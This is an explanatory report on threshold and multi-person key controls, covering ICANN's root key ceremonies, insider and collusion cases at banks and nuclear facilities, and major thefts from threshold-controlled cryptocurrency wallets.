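| Number | Seven at each site | Seven in all |
| Threshold | Three | Five |
| What each one holds | The key to a deposit box at the site, which contains a smart card | A share in a tamper-evident bag, kept somewhere the holder controls |
| What they can do together | Activate an HSM | Reconstruct the key that decrypts the backups |

The two thresholds suit different jobs. ICANN needs crypto officers several times a year, and some travel from other continents, so it helps that four of the seven can be absent. It needs the recovery keyholders only after a disaster, but they could do more harm. Anyone with enough of their shares and a stolen backup could load the KSK into a device elsewhere, unobserved. That is presumably why their threshold is higher. Losing three shares would make the backups useless, but the HSMs would keep working.

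Using an HSM takes seven people in four roles, including the administrator, the internal witness and the two controllers who open the safes, and nobody may hold two roles. The practice statement still contains the 5% dishonesty rate and the one-in-a-million target that Kolkman quoted.

### One ceremony in order

ICANN normally holds four key ceremonies a year, two at each site. Before each one, Verisign sends a request containing the public halves of its keys for the coming quarter. ICANN's staff confirm by telephone, or through another separate channel, that nobody has altered the request. The ceremony then follows a written script.

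1. **Entry.** Participants pass through several layers of doors, each with its own log and cameras. The administrator and the internal witness must open the safe room together.
2. **Safes.** One controller opens the safe that holds the HSMs, and another opens the safe that holds the officers' deposit boxes.
3. **Bags.** At least three officers unlock their boxes and take out their smart cards. They check the seals and serial numbers on the bags for signs that someone has been inside.
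4. **Computer.** The administrator sets the clock by hand on a computer that has no network connection. Staff check a digital fingerprint of its software and load Verisign's request from a portable drive.
5. **Activation.** The officers' cards go into the HSM one at a time, with a PIN for each.
6. **Signing.** The software checks that Verisign controls the keys in the request. The HSM then signs nine sets of keys, one for each ten-day period of the quarter. Each signature lasts 21 days, so that consecutive ones overlap.
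7. **Closing.** Three cards deactivate the HSM, preferably ones that did not activate it, which has the useful effect of testing more of the cards. The equipment goes back into sealed bags and the safes, and staff send the signatures to Verisign.

Anyone can watch the live broadcast, and a few people can attend in person, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59*. Afterwards IANA, which ICANN runs through an affiliate, posts a copy of the script with the administrator's notes. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 58* also offers the signing logs, the computer's operating system and footage from three cameras. A skeptic can check much of the work without trusting anyone who was in the room. Staff review the security logs after every ceremony and archive them for at least ten years, and an outside accounting firm audits the whole operation every year.

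### What the volunteers can and cannot prevent

The officers never handle the KSK itself, since ICANN's employees do the signing. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one officer describes the duties as bringing a key and observing.

Observation matters because ICANN's staff can drill open the deposit boxes in an emergency. Kolkman gives this as the reason for keeping the smart cards in the same building as the HSMs. Against ICANN's own staff, the three-officer threshold therefore serves more to reveal a break-in than to prevent one. Each site has only two ceremonies a year, so the officers might not find the damage for six months. Cameras and door logs should reveal a break-in much sooner, but ICANN runs those too.

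ICANN says that after a theft it could publish an interim key within 48 hours. Operators around the world would then have to make sure their resolvers accepted it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) covers theft and loss.

Detection deters people who would suffer if others found out. ICANN, for example, could lose its role if it were caught misusing the KSK. Detection does much less to stop a thief who needs the key for one afternoon and expects to be gone by the next ceremony. Its value also depends on whether the harm can be repaired. A forged web address can be corrected, but finding a broken seal on a nuclear weapon's lock does little good if someone has already used the weapon.

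Both sites are in the United States, and the officer writing for APNIC worries that its government could keep the volunteer officers away. He suggests considering further sites near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore. Choosing officers from separate employers does not remove this common-cause failure, because the US government could also put pressure on ICANN, Verisign and any officer who lived in the country.

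### When the script did not fit

Small departures from the script are common, and the administrator records them as "exceptions". Kolkman saw two in November 2015, and neither worried him. An officer wrote in LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing* that the April 2025 ceremony was his first in two years without an exception. Three larger departures are more useful for understanding the design.

The first came just after ICANN generated the KSK in Virginia in June 2010, when it had to get a copy to California for the second ceremony. In an email exchange that July, Moreau (2010), a Canadian security consultant, asked how ICANN had protected the key material on the way. Jakob Schlyter, a member of the design team, replied that ICANN staff had carried it. Moreau pointed out that no dual-control rule had applied to the journey, so the main protection had been tamper-evident bags. He proposed a courier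 role in which three out of four or five people would have to act together.

Moreau's criticism was fair. He still said he would trust the root key, and he acknowledged that the HSM technology added further controls. The current practice statement does not list couriers among its trusted roles. Backups still travel between sites by courier, and no threshold applies to the courier, but the backups are encrypted and decrypting them takes five recovery keyholders.

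In February 2020 a safe lock failed at the California site, and locksmiths reportedly had to drill it open. IANA's list of ceremonies, *Key Signing Ceremonies*, shows that the signing took place on Sunday, February 16. The delay did no harm because the rules require each ceremony to take place at least 33 days before the new quarter, and this one was 12 days ahead of that deadline. IANA also keeps the day after each scheduled ceremony in reserve.

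The pandemic was a harder test because the officers could not travel to the April 2020 ceremony. Several sent their box keys to ICANN's staff and watched by video, which left the staff with everything they needed to activate an HSM. The officers could still look for signs of tampering, but only through a camera that ICANN controlled.

To avoid repeating this every three months, ICANN signed enough keys for three quarters at once, and it did the same in February 2021, so two ceremonies replaced six. Signing so far ahead is risky because if someone stole one of Verisign's future keys, a valid signature for it would already exist. Under the practice statement, ICANN normally may not create signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead. In a disaster it may, but it must withhold them until they come within the limit, and executives at both ICANN and Verisign must approve.

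The practice statement also allows broader departures from procedure in a disaster, provided that ICANN's side documents and announces them. These departures require the consent of the operator's own management. The volunteers have no formal veto, so in an emergency they have to rely on publicity.

### Replacing people and machines

The practice statement says that volunteers serve limited terms, but some of the original officers stayed for up to fifteen years. Experienced officers know what a normal ceremony looks like, but after that long they may also be too used to the staff they are supposed to watch. According to IANA's list, ICANN, which has 21 volunteer posts, replaced five volunteers from 2013 through 2021 and fourteen from 2022 through 2025. It never replaced more than two at a single ceremony, so the newcomers always had experienced colleagues.

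ICANN had less control over when it replaced its HSMs. In April 2023 IANA announced that their manufacturer was leaving the business, in a notice copied to the forum thread *DNS Security and Key Ceremonies*. The devices had the highest rating under the US government's standard, level 4, and could not export a private key to another company's device. This restriction made the KSK harder to steal, but it also kept ICANN from changing suppliers without changing the key.

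Two weeks later ICANN went ahead with its plan to generate a new KSK on the old devices, but then abandoned that key. It generated another in April 2024 on HSMs from a new supplier. In the meantime it put three more HSMs into service, apparently spares of the old type, to keep the existing key usable. The practice statement now accepts level 3 devices, so the change of supplier probably brought somewhat weaker protection against physical attack.

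### Changing the key itself

Changing the KSK is risky because every resolver that checks signatures needs a copy of the key's public half. A resolver that misses the change will reject every answer. The practice statement calls for a new key after five years of operation, or sooner if necessary, but the first two were each used for about eight.

ICANN planned the first change for October 2017 but postponed it for a year because measurements of how many resolvers were ready proved too noisy to rely on (Arends, 2026, *Root KSK Rollover 2026*). The change went ahead on October 11, 2018, with few disruptions. In CircleID's *Recognizing Lessons Learned From the First DNSSEC Key Rollover* (2019), Verisign gave much of the credit to its own and ICANN's outreach. Verisign is not a neutral judge, but a serious failure would have been hard to hide from the many people who measure internet traffic.

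ICANN then hoped to change the key every three years, but the pandemic and the loss of its HSM supplier disrupted that plan. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* explains how the second change worked. The new key appeared in the root zone on January 11, 2025, 21 months before ICANN used it. Resolvers that update themselves watch a new key for 30 days and begin to trust it if the old key keeps signing it. In spring 2025 about 90 percent of resolvers had accepted the new key, according to a Verisign study that LACNIC's officer cites.

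The switch took place on October 11, 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that it had gone as planned, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry. ICANN had received reports of some affected systems and was still assessing them. The notice does not give the number of affected systems.

ICANN can still return to the old key until January 11, 2027, when it plans to revoke that key. It will remove the old key from the root zone on March 22 and delete the private half at a ceremony on April 29. It plans to generate the next KSK a day later. The switch to that key would run until 2030, and ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) would use it to move to a different type of signature, though not one that resists quantum computers.

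### Sixteen years without a known theft

Nobody is known to have stolen or misused the KSK since it went into service in July 2010. IANA (2026) reported a sixteenth consecutive annual audit of the key without exceptions. (An auditor's exception is a failure of a control, so a ceremony can depart from its script without causing one.)

This record is weaker evidence of resistance to insiders than it seems. Even if the chance of a theft had been 17 percent every year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of sixteen years without one. Perhaps few adversaries have tried, since someone who wants to impersonate a bank can steal the password to the bank's DNS account instead of recruiting seven people. A successful thief might also have escaped notice by using the key against only a few victims.

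The record is better evidence that a threshold arrangement can avoid lock-out. By August 2026 ICANN had completed 62 numbered ceremonies, with officers who mostly had to travel to attend. Over that time it lost the use of a safe, its officers became unable to travel, and it lost its only HSM supplier, but the root zone never ran out of valid signatures.

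## Insiders, collusion and slackening routine in guarded facilities

There are no known thefts of the internet's root key to learn from, but insiders have robbed banks and museums, sold military secrets and stolen nuclear material. In CISAC's *Insider Threats*, a recorded discussion at Stanford University, Sagan recalled that he and Bunn had argued about how many guards a nuclear site needs, then realized that they lacked good evidence about real insiders. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, they collected cases in which organizations had misjudged their own people, and found that insiders had carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Insiders are therefore the main danger, but this finding doesn't show how many of the people with access ever turn against their employer.

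### How often insiders act together

Bunn and Sagan took several figures from *Insider Crime* (Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues, 1990), a study by the RAND Corporation for the US Department of Energy. The researchers had almost no nuclear cases, so they studied ordinary crimes against employers. They started with 97 but dropped 22, mostly because the public record was too thin or the crime was unsolved, and another 13 because the victims, mainly banks and armored-car companies, would not discuss them.

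Lone insiders committed 18 of the remaining 62 crimes, insiders working with outsiders committed 32, and groups of insiders alone committed 12. Eight of the 32 involved more than one insider, so at least two insiders took part in 20 of the 62 crimes, or about a third. Bunn and Sagan cite the study for a figure of about 10 percent, which seems too low even if one counts only the 12 crimes committed by groups of insiders alone (19 percent).

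The same study found that guards were responsible for 41 percent of the crimes at guarded sites, or about 15 of 37, judging by its breakdown. Guards are well placed to steal because they can reach the valuables and usually control the alarms. But Hoffman and colleagues did not know what share of the employees were guards, and at armored-car companies most employees probably were. The figure is a good reason to watch the guards, but it does not show that they are less honest than other employees.

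Three other collections of cases also contain a good deal of collusion. An earlier RAND study, *Major Crimes as Analogs to Potential Threats to Nuclear Facilities and Programs* (Reinstedt and Westbury, 1980), shares some crimes with the 1990 one, so the two are not independent. *The Perfect Heist* (Lafleur, Purvis and colleagues, 2015), written for Sandia National Laboratories, examines some of the world's largest robberies. The largest collection is *Occupational Fraud 2026*, for which the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE, 2026) asked examiners about frauds they had investigated.

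| Collection | Size | Main bias | Evidence of collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstedt and Westbury | 121 major crimes, 36 with insiders | Relied heavily on press reports | Insiders more likely to be involved as the loot grew |
| Hoffman and colleagues | 62 insider crimes | Left out unsolved crimes and victims who would not talk | At least two insiders in about a third |
| Lafleur and colleagues | 23 heists | Chose only sophisticated, high-value crimes | Several insiders "not uncommon" |
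| ACFE | 2,402 frauds | Includes only frauds that someone detected and investigated | Two or more people in 49% |

The median loss in ACFE's cases rose from $55,000 for a lone fraudster to $125,000 for two people and $324,000 for three or more. ACFE suggests that a group can get around controls that would stop one person. That is plausible, but a larger fraud may also need more people. Only about half of the accomplices were fellow employees. Many of the others were vendors or customers, who could not have supplied the second signature that a company requires from its own staff.

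These collections can't show how likely an employee is to turn, because they leave out people who had the same opportunity and stayed honest. And none of the organizations in the 1990 study had security like a nuclear site's. But the cases are good evidence against treating conspiracies as too rare to plan for. In a survey that Bunn and Sagan cite, most nuclear security experts considered a lone insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of a group.

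Hoffman and colleagues found that only two of the 12 insider groups had needed a particular person's help. In most of the others, the accomplices mainly gave one another courage. People who work together every day learn to trust each other, which makes it less risky to suggest a crime, so a two-person rule that keeps the same partners together for months could make conspiracy easier. Changing partners often should help, and the researchers thought that rotating supervisors would probably have prevented many of the group crimes.

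Some organizations did not enforce their two-person rules. A bank in Nevada forbade employees to open the vault alone, but a supervisor was able to burgle it at night because nobody enforced the rule.

### Coercing both keyholders

At about 6:30 a.m. on November 26, 1983, six armed men entered a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport in London. Two guards held the keys to the vault, and each knew part of the combination. The robbers poured a flammable liquid over both of them and threatened their lives until they gave in. The gang left with three tons of gold and two boxes of diamonds. According to Pedersen, an employee who pretended to be one of the victims had given the robbers a front-door key, information about the alarms, and the identities of the two guards.

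The Northern Bank robbers in Belfast took more time, holding relatives of two keyholders, Kevin McMullan and Chris Ward, hostage. Some of the robbers posed as police officers to get into McMullan's home. The next day both men worked until the bank closed, and their colleagues evidently noticed nothing wrong enough to stop them. Prosecutors later charged Ward with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

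Lafleur and colleagues found that coerced insiders were by far the most common kind of insider in the 23 heists they studied. Reinstedt and Westbury found that crimes involving coercion were very successful, although newspapers may be more likely to report the ones that succeed.

In both robberies the criminals knew who the keyholders were and could reach them at the same time. The Brink's-Mat robbers could have threatened a third keyholder in the warehouse too. Requiring approval from someone elsewhere, whose name the staff did not know, would have been more useful. The outside unlock code gives Minuteman crews this kind of protection. A delay can also help, because a vault that stays shut for hours after both keys turn gives somebody time to notice that a family is missing. A nuclear force that may have to respond within minutes cannot use such a delay.

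### Secrets that one person can carry away

A spy may not need the second key. Christopher Cooke, a young Air Force officer on a Titan II missile launch crew, contacted the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1980 and passed on secrets. According to Sagan, he sold information about launch codes. The Air Force arrested him in 1981, but a military court ordered his release because investigators had in effect promised him immunity.

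Cooke could not have launched a missile alone, but he could remember or copy what he read, and the officer beside him had no easy way to prevent it. Changing the codes helps only after someone discovers the leak.

For about 17 years, until 1985, Navy communications specialist John Walker sold the Soviet Union material that helped it read encrypted American messages. He recruited a friend, his brother and his son. Screeners would ordinarily have regarded those ties as harmless or even reassuring. His former wife eventually reported him to the FBI.

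Better physical controls might have limited another Navy spy, Glenn Souther, who worked at a top-secret facility in the 1980s. Camp and Williams note in *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation* that the facility kept no record of when employees came and went. Souther came in at odd hours and read files unrelated to his job. A two-person rule for the most sensitive files would have made this harder. As with Walker, the warning came from a former wife, but investigators discounted it in 1982, and Souther later defected.

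Screening for money problems would miss many spies. A Defense Department study described in *NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten, 2019) found that money was the only motive for 74 percent of the American spies in its 1980s group, but for 7 percent of those from 1990 to 2007. In the later group, 57 percent spied because of divided loyalties. Organizations that base their screening on past spies may therefore look for the wrong signs.

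### Misplaced trust in colleagues

In 1984, after Indira Gandhi sent troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar, officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused, asking how she could claim to be secular if she removed people of one community from her own house. That October, two guards who had arranged to be on duty together killed her. One of them, Beant Singh, was a personal favorite. The other had recently joined her security force, which officials had strengthened because of death threats.

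Bunn and Sagan use the case to warn against assuming that insider threats happen only in other organizations. The case also illustrates a dilemma, because excluding guards by religion would have been unjust to the loyal ones and politically damaging. A rule limiting how close any armed guard could get, or which guards could choose their own partners, would not have singled anyone out.

Robert Hanssen, a spy inside the FBI, was a senior counterintelligence analyst whose job gave him access to the systems that might have exposed him. He searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him, and he avoided moves within the bureau that would have required a lie detector test. Bunn and Sagan conclude that the people who know most about an organization's defenses need especially close supervision.

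Background checks are a weak defense against people who change after being hired. ASIS International (2026) reports that 88 percent of the fraudsters in ACFE's latest study had passed their pre-employment checks with no red flags. The military's reliability program has also missed dangerous people, despite continuing evaluations. At the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, which then housed 1,700 nuclear weapons, people certified under the program committed two murders, a murder-suicide and a suicide within one year. The program is supposed to detect this kind of instability, although none of these acts was an attempt to misuse a nuclear weapon.

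Colleagues often notice warning signs before an insider acts. In one study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97 percent had already worried a supervisor or coworker. The signs are less useful than this figure suggests, because such a study leaves out people who behave oddly but never sabotage anything. Similarly, about 39 percent of the fraudsters in the ACFE's data lived beyond their means, but many honest people do too.

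People may fail to act on even very clear warnings. Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, openly defended suicide bombers for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009, yet his formal evaluations stayed positive. The Army was short of psychiatrists, removing an officer was slow and troublesome, and his colleagues knew he would soon transfer to another base. Camp and Williams found no strong habit of reporting suspicions in any of the seven insider cases they studied at nuclear and radiological sites. In at least two, coworkers knew what was happening but kept quiet because someone had pressured them or because they sympathized.

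Schouten cites research on what discourages people from speaking up, such as the suspect's seniority, doubts about confidentiality, and uncertainty about whom to tell. An organization can reduce these problems. Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds in ACFE's study, far more than any other method, and more than half of the tips came from employees.

### How a routine decays

In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four layers of fencing at Y-12, a site in Tennessee that holds enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They set off several alarms and hammered on the storage building for some time before anyone came. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras that guards needed to check alarms had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering before dawn and assumed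 it was construction work.

Ignoring alarms is a bad habit, but when nearly all of them are false, a guard who stops checking saves effort and rarely misses a real threat. Managers can similarly excuse a lapse because it did no harm. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, an inspector found that a guard at an American nuclear facility had been asleep for more than half an hour. Officials did not treat this as a serious problem, because no terrorists had been attacking at the time.

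On August 29, 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota prepared 12 cruise missiles for a flight to Louisiana. All were supposed to carry dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear ones. The crews who removed, towed and loaded the missiles skipped the checks that would have revealed the mistake. A member of the bomber's crew inspected only the missiles under one wing, all of which had dummy warheads. The bomber stood overnight without the special guard that nuclear weapons require, and flew to Louisiana the next day. About 36 hours passed before a ground crew there discovered the nuclear warheads.

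The airmen at Minot never worked alone, so a headcount would not have revealed the problem. Each team could assume that the previous one had checked, which is the social shirking that Sagan had described three years earlier.

Missile crews also relaxed a rule that protected them from intruders. One officer in an underground launch center may sleep while the other stays on duty, but the blast door must then be closed. In 2013 the Air Force acknowledged that crews at two bases had left the door open while one officer slept. An intruder would still have had to get past the guards and fences above ground. A crew that had seen no intruder in years could easily see closing the door as a nuisance.

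Bunn and Sagan quote one specialist's estimate that at least 30 percent of the security rules in any large organization are pointless or harmful. The number is a guess, but it is sensible to advise managers to remove such rules regularly, because employees who have to obey silly rules learn to ignore important ones too.

### The cheating at Malmstrom

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency tests. Some had texted answers to others, and some had known about the cheating but not reported it. The Air Force first implicated 34 officers, and by the end of the month it had suspended 92, about half the launch officers at the base.

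The pass mark was 90 percent, but officers believed they needed perfect scores to get good assignments and promotions. Deborah Lee James, the secretary of the Air Force, said after visiting the missile bases that this pressure had created a climate of fear. An officer who took the test honestly and got one question wrong could fall behind colleagues who had cheated. Officers probably saw helping a crewmate cheat more as loyalty than as corruption.

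The two-person rule relied on these same officers to catch one another's mistakes. If half of them were involved and the Air Force had paired officers at random, both officers would have been implicated in about a quarter of the crews, and at least one in about three-quarters. Officers who covered for each other on a test might also cover for a partner who had left a door open or mishandled a code. The rule also depends on each officer understanding the procedures, and the cheating hid how well they did.

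The scandal is much better evidence that a close-knit group can keep a secret from its commanders than that half the officers would have joined a plot to launch missiles. Sharing test answers is common, and the officers may have thought it harmless. They also had to show their skills in simulators, where copying was harder.

Managers can cheat for the same reasons. In 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general found that the company guarding Y-12 had for years rigged mock attacks on the site. Its managers told guards up to three weeks in advance how many attackers would come and which buildings they would target. Several participants said guards had also disabled the sensors in their laser-tag equipment so that it could not record them as shot. The company had earned ratings of "outstanding" and $2.2 million in bonuses.

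After the Malmstrom scandal, the Air Force removed nine commanders and replaced numerical test scores with pass or fail. The grading change took away much of the reason to cheat. An organization can also learn more from surprise tests, such as planting a wrong serial number in a routine inspection to see whether the second person notices. It could also reward people who report problems, even when the results are embarrassing.

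### What the safeguards have caught

There is no known case of an unauthorized nuclear detonation, despite decades of espionage, drunkenness, carelessness and cheating among people who worked around the weapons. This is partly because the safeguards do not all depend on the same people. The airmen at Minot lost track of six warheads, but they did not have the codes to use them. The crew members who cheated at Malmstrom could turn their keys, but still needed an unlock code and another crew's cooperation.

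Staff and routine checks also caught some failures. A ground crew in Louisiana noticed the missiles from Minot during its normal work. Outside the nuclear field, accounting and auditing led to the thieves in four of the 12 insider groups that Hoffman and colleagues studied. At Malmstrom, however, investigators found the cheating only because they had examined officers' phones while looking into drug use.

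As with the root key, a clean record cannot rule out a substantial risk. If the chance of an unauthorized detonation had been 1 percent every year since 1945, there would have been a 44 percent chance of none by now. Most of the known lapses happened when nobody was trying to exploit them. An insider who planned to steal a warhead and knew the habits at Minot would have been far more dangerous than the tired or careless airmen who made the mistake.

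### Cases that never reach the record

Organizations dislike publicizing their failures, and nuclear organizations can often classify them. Bunn and Sagan think secrecy has probably kept some serious cases out of their collection. International Energy Associates' *Insider adversary study for the Office of Safeguards and Security*, which reviewed insider crimes for the Energy Department, found that filing practices and reporting standards varied among the department's offices, facilities and contractors, so a site with many recorded incidents may only keep better records than one with few.

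Secrecy also keeps organizations from learning from their own insider cases. In CISAC's transcript, Sagan recalls that when he and Bunn spoke at the Livermore weapons laboratory, they were amazed at how few of the staff knew about the laboratory's past cases. Nuclear operators routinely share reports of safety accidents with one another, but Bunn and Sagan found nothing comparable for security. Publishing every detail could help a future thief, but sharing reports confidentially among operators would avoid most of that risk.

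The missing cases could make estimates of collusion too high or too low. Investigators may find conspiracies more often than lone thefts, because a conspiracy has more members who might confess or talk carelessly. But conspirators can also falsify one another's records and vouch for each other, as the Malmstrom officers did, and the best-organized groups may never be found. The known cases therefore cannot provide a reliable estimate of the chance that two keyholders are corrupt together, which a designer most needs to know when choosing a threshold.

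An insider can remain unidentified even when the crime is obvious. In 2014 someone sabotaged the Doel 4 nuclear reactor in Belgium, and six years later, according to Camp and Williams, investigators still had not identified who did it.

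## Thefts from cryptocurrency wallets under threshold control

Cryptocurrency thefts are much harder to hide than lapses at a nuclear site. Every payment appears on a blockchain, a public ledger shared by many computers, so outsiders can trace a theft and often reconstruct how it happened. Owners protect many of the largest holdings with k-of-n rules, and a thief who defeats one can take the money from another country. The thieves include hackers working for the North Korean government. Crystal Intelligence's *The 10 Biggest Crypto Hacks in History* (2025, updated November 2026) lists the ten largest thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges, which total more than $10 billion. Not all of that money was under a threshold rule, but attackers have clearly tried much harder to defeat these rules than anyone is known to have tried to defeat the controls on the internet's root key.

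### Several keys, or one key in pieces

A multi-signature wallet pays out only after k of n keyholders have each signed with their own key. Usually a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, stores the list of keys and counts the signatures. A threshold signature instead uses shares of a single key.

With a multi-signature wallet, anyone can usually look up the threshold and see which keys approved a payment. A threshold signature leaves no such record. The threshold exists only in the keyholders' software, so a thief who reconstructs the key can ignore it.

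### Ronin: four validators and a forgotten permission

Ronin is a blockchain for the video game *Axie Infinity*. Players move money between Ronin and Ethereum, a much larger blockchain, through a service called a bridge. In 2022 a withdrawal from the bridge needed signatures from five of nine validators, the computers that approve transactions. On March 23 of that year, thieves took 173,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 25.5 million digital dollars, together worth more than $500 million.

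Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators, and a separate organization, the Axie DAO, ran another. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, Sky Mavis asked the DAO in November 2021 for help with a surge of users, and the DAO gave the company permission to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. When attackers tricked a Sky Mavis employee and got into the company's systems, they gained its four signatures and could use the old permission to obtain the fifth from the DAO's validator.

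This was false independence, because one break-in was enough to defeat a rule that appeared to require five separate ones. Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user tried and failed to withdraw 5,000 ether.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) blamed the small number of validators. That is only partly right, because nine would have given much better protection if nine unrelated organizations had run them. The alert also explained that the company had set the threshold at five because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network. After the theft, Ronin raised the threshold to eight, so any two validators could halt the bridge. If each validator was out of service 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, the bridge would be halted about 7 percent of the time, compared with 0.003 percent under the old rule. Ronin soon began adding validators.

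### Multichain: one account behind the servers

Multichain, another bridge, used threshold signatures, with the key shares on servers that several operators were supposed to run. On May 21, 2023, Chinese police detained its chief executive, known as Zhaojun. The operators then found they could no longer get into the servers. According to the company's statement, quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023), all the servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which nobody else on the team could log in to.

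Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, reproduced the statement and reported that users' money was stuck in transit within days. In early July, somebody moved about $130 million out of Multichain. Web3 is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China* reports that the company said it did not know who. The company said Zhaojun's sister moved another $107 million a few days later to keep it safe, and that police then detained her too. Blockworks' *Multichain* instead says Zhaojun and his sister moved the $130 million.

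The company had an interest in blaming someone who could not reply, but the operators lost access after police detained him, which supports its claim that everything depended on his account.

Splitting a key across several servers protects it from a thief who breaks into one of them, but whoever administers all the servers can switch them off and may be able to copy every share. This weakness is easy to overlook because the shares can be on different machines. An organization could check for it by finding out whether any one person's password or missed payment could stop enough machines to cause a lock-out.

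### Bybit: signers who approved the wrong transaction

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, including some 400,000 ether, according to Check Point Research. The FBI blamed North Korea. The money was in a "cold" wallet, which keeps its keys offline, and several authorized people had to sign any transaction. They signed through a web page run by a supplier called Safe.

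The attackers first broke into the laptop of one of Safe's developers. CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack* reports that they took over cloud sessions that were already logged in, which let them avoid the usual second identity check. They then changed the code behind the web page. NCC Group, a security company, explains that the page worked normally except when Bybit was about to carry out a transaction. The signers saw what looked like a routine internal transfer, but their signatures gave the attackers control of the wallet's smart contract.

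Two security firms, Sygnia and Verichains, traced the theft to Safe. DL News reported that Sygnia found no sign of a break-in at Bybit and no flaw in Safe's smart contracts. Bybit had a reason to blame its supplier, but Safe's own investigation reached the same conclusion, according to CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability*, so this finding is well established.

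Bybit's signers were tricked into consenting. They were separate people with genuine keys, and apparently none of them was disloyal. Raising the threshold would mainly have shown the same false page to more people. Automated monitoring did not help much either. According to Communications of the ACM, a monitor looking for unusual payments was unlikely to check a supplier's laptop or an update to its web page.

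### Flaws in the signing software

Nothing in the published accounts of these three cases suggests that anyone broke the underlying mathematics. Attacks on the threshold-signing process itself are rarer but do happen.

THORChain, a network for exchanging one cryptocurrency for another, lost about $10.7 million on May 15, 2026. It held its funds in five vaults, each with a key divided among a group of validators. Anyone who put up a large enough deposit could run a validator, and the attacker's validator joined on May 13. According to THORChain, the attacker combined three minor weaknesses in its copy of a widely used signing library, which together leaked a little of the other validators' secret information whenever a joint signing failed. After 864 failures, the attacker had enough to reconstruct one vault's whole key.

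THORChain's validators normally refuse to sign a payment that would leave a vault short of funds. But the attacker could now sign alone, which bypassed this check. A second automatic check halted trading minutes after the theft, according to THORChain's earlier report.

The library's maintainers had fixed all three weaknesses by 2024, though nobody had realized they were dangerous together. THORChain had reviewed them, judged that none justified an urgent update, and focused on moving to a different signing method. This decision was understandable, since changing cryptographic code can introduce new mistakes, but it left the network exposed for years. zkSecurity's *Announcing mpcsec.org* describes a new public reference on errors that keep recurring in such software, even when the scheme is sound in theory.

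Flaws in ordinary software can be just as dangerous. On November 21, 2026, a thief took about $12.6 million from Chainflip, a similar network. Chainflip required 100 of its 150 validators to sign and changed the key every three days, according to Molly White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*. Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) says the thief used stolen key shares to produce valid signatures outside the network. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* adds that a flaw in a third-party networking library let the thief run programs on the validators' machines and extract the shares.

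Even a threshold of 100 gave little protection against this common-cause failure.

### How much theft comes from keys and approvals

The largest theft on record was from Binance, which lost about $6.3 billion on October 29, 2026. Exchanges pay routine withdrawals from "hot" wallets, which are connected to the internet and can sign without a person's approval. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, writes that nobody stole Binance's keys, because its own systems signed everything the attacker wanted. One signed instruction gave the attacker's program control of a wallet containing more than $2.5 billion. Bybit's signers had made the same kind of mistake, handing over a whole wallet instead of approving a payment. Dividing Binance's keys among several machines would not have helped if every machine had accepted the same false request.

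In April 2026, thieves took about $285 million from Drift and $292 million from KelpDAO, two cryptocurrency services. Protos' *Crypto hackers snatch over $1B in 68 incidents this year* reports that neither theft exploited a flaw in a smart contract. The security firm Blockaid found that in two of the four largest thefts in the first half of 2026, attackers began with deceptive approaches on LinkedIn and went on to compromise the signers of a multi-signature wallet (The Block, *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026*, 2026).

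Other figures point the same way:

- In the first half of 2025, mismanaged multi-signature wallets and falsified displays caused most of the major thefts, according to data from the security firm Hacken in CryptoNewz (2025).
- In the first half of 2026, flaws in smart contracts caused more incidents than another category of theft that accounted for 74 percent of the money. Unchained, reporting Blockaid's data, concluded that investors should ask who holds the keys and how transactions get authorized.
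- In November 2026, 11 wallet breaches accounted for $207.6 million of $268.2 million in losses, or 77 percent, according to Rivas (2026), in *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*.

These percentages depend heavily on a few very large thefts. Three thefts accounted for more than two-thirds of the money stolen in 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. "Wallet breaches" can also include wallets with only one key. And owners tend to put their largest sums under threshold control, so such wallets would be among the largest thefts even if they were safer than the alternatives. The figures are good evidence that attackers now target keyholders and their equipment, but we can't tell from them how often a well-run threshold wallet fails, because nobody counts failed attacks.

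### Defenses

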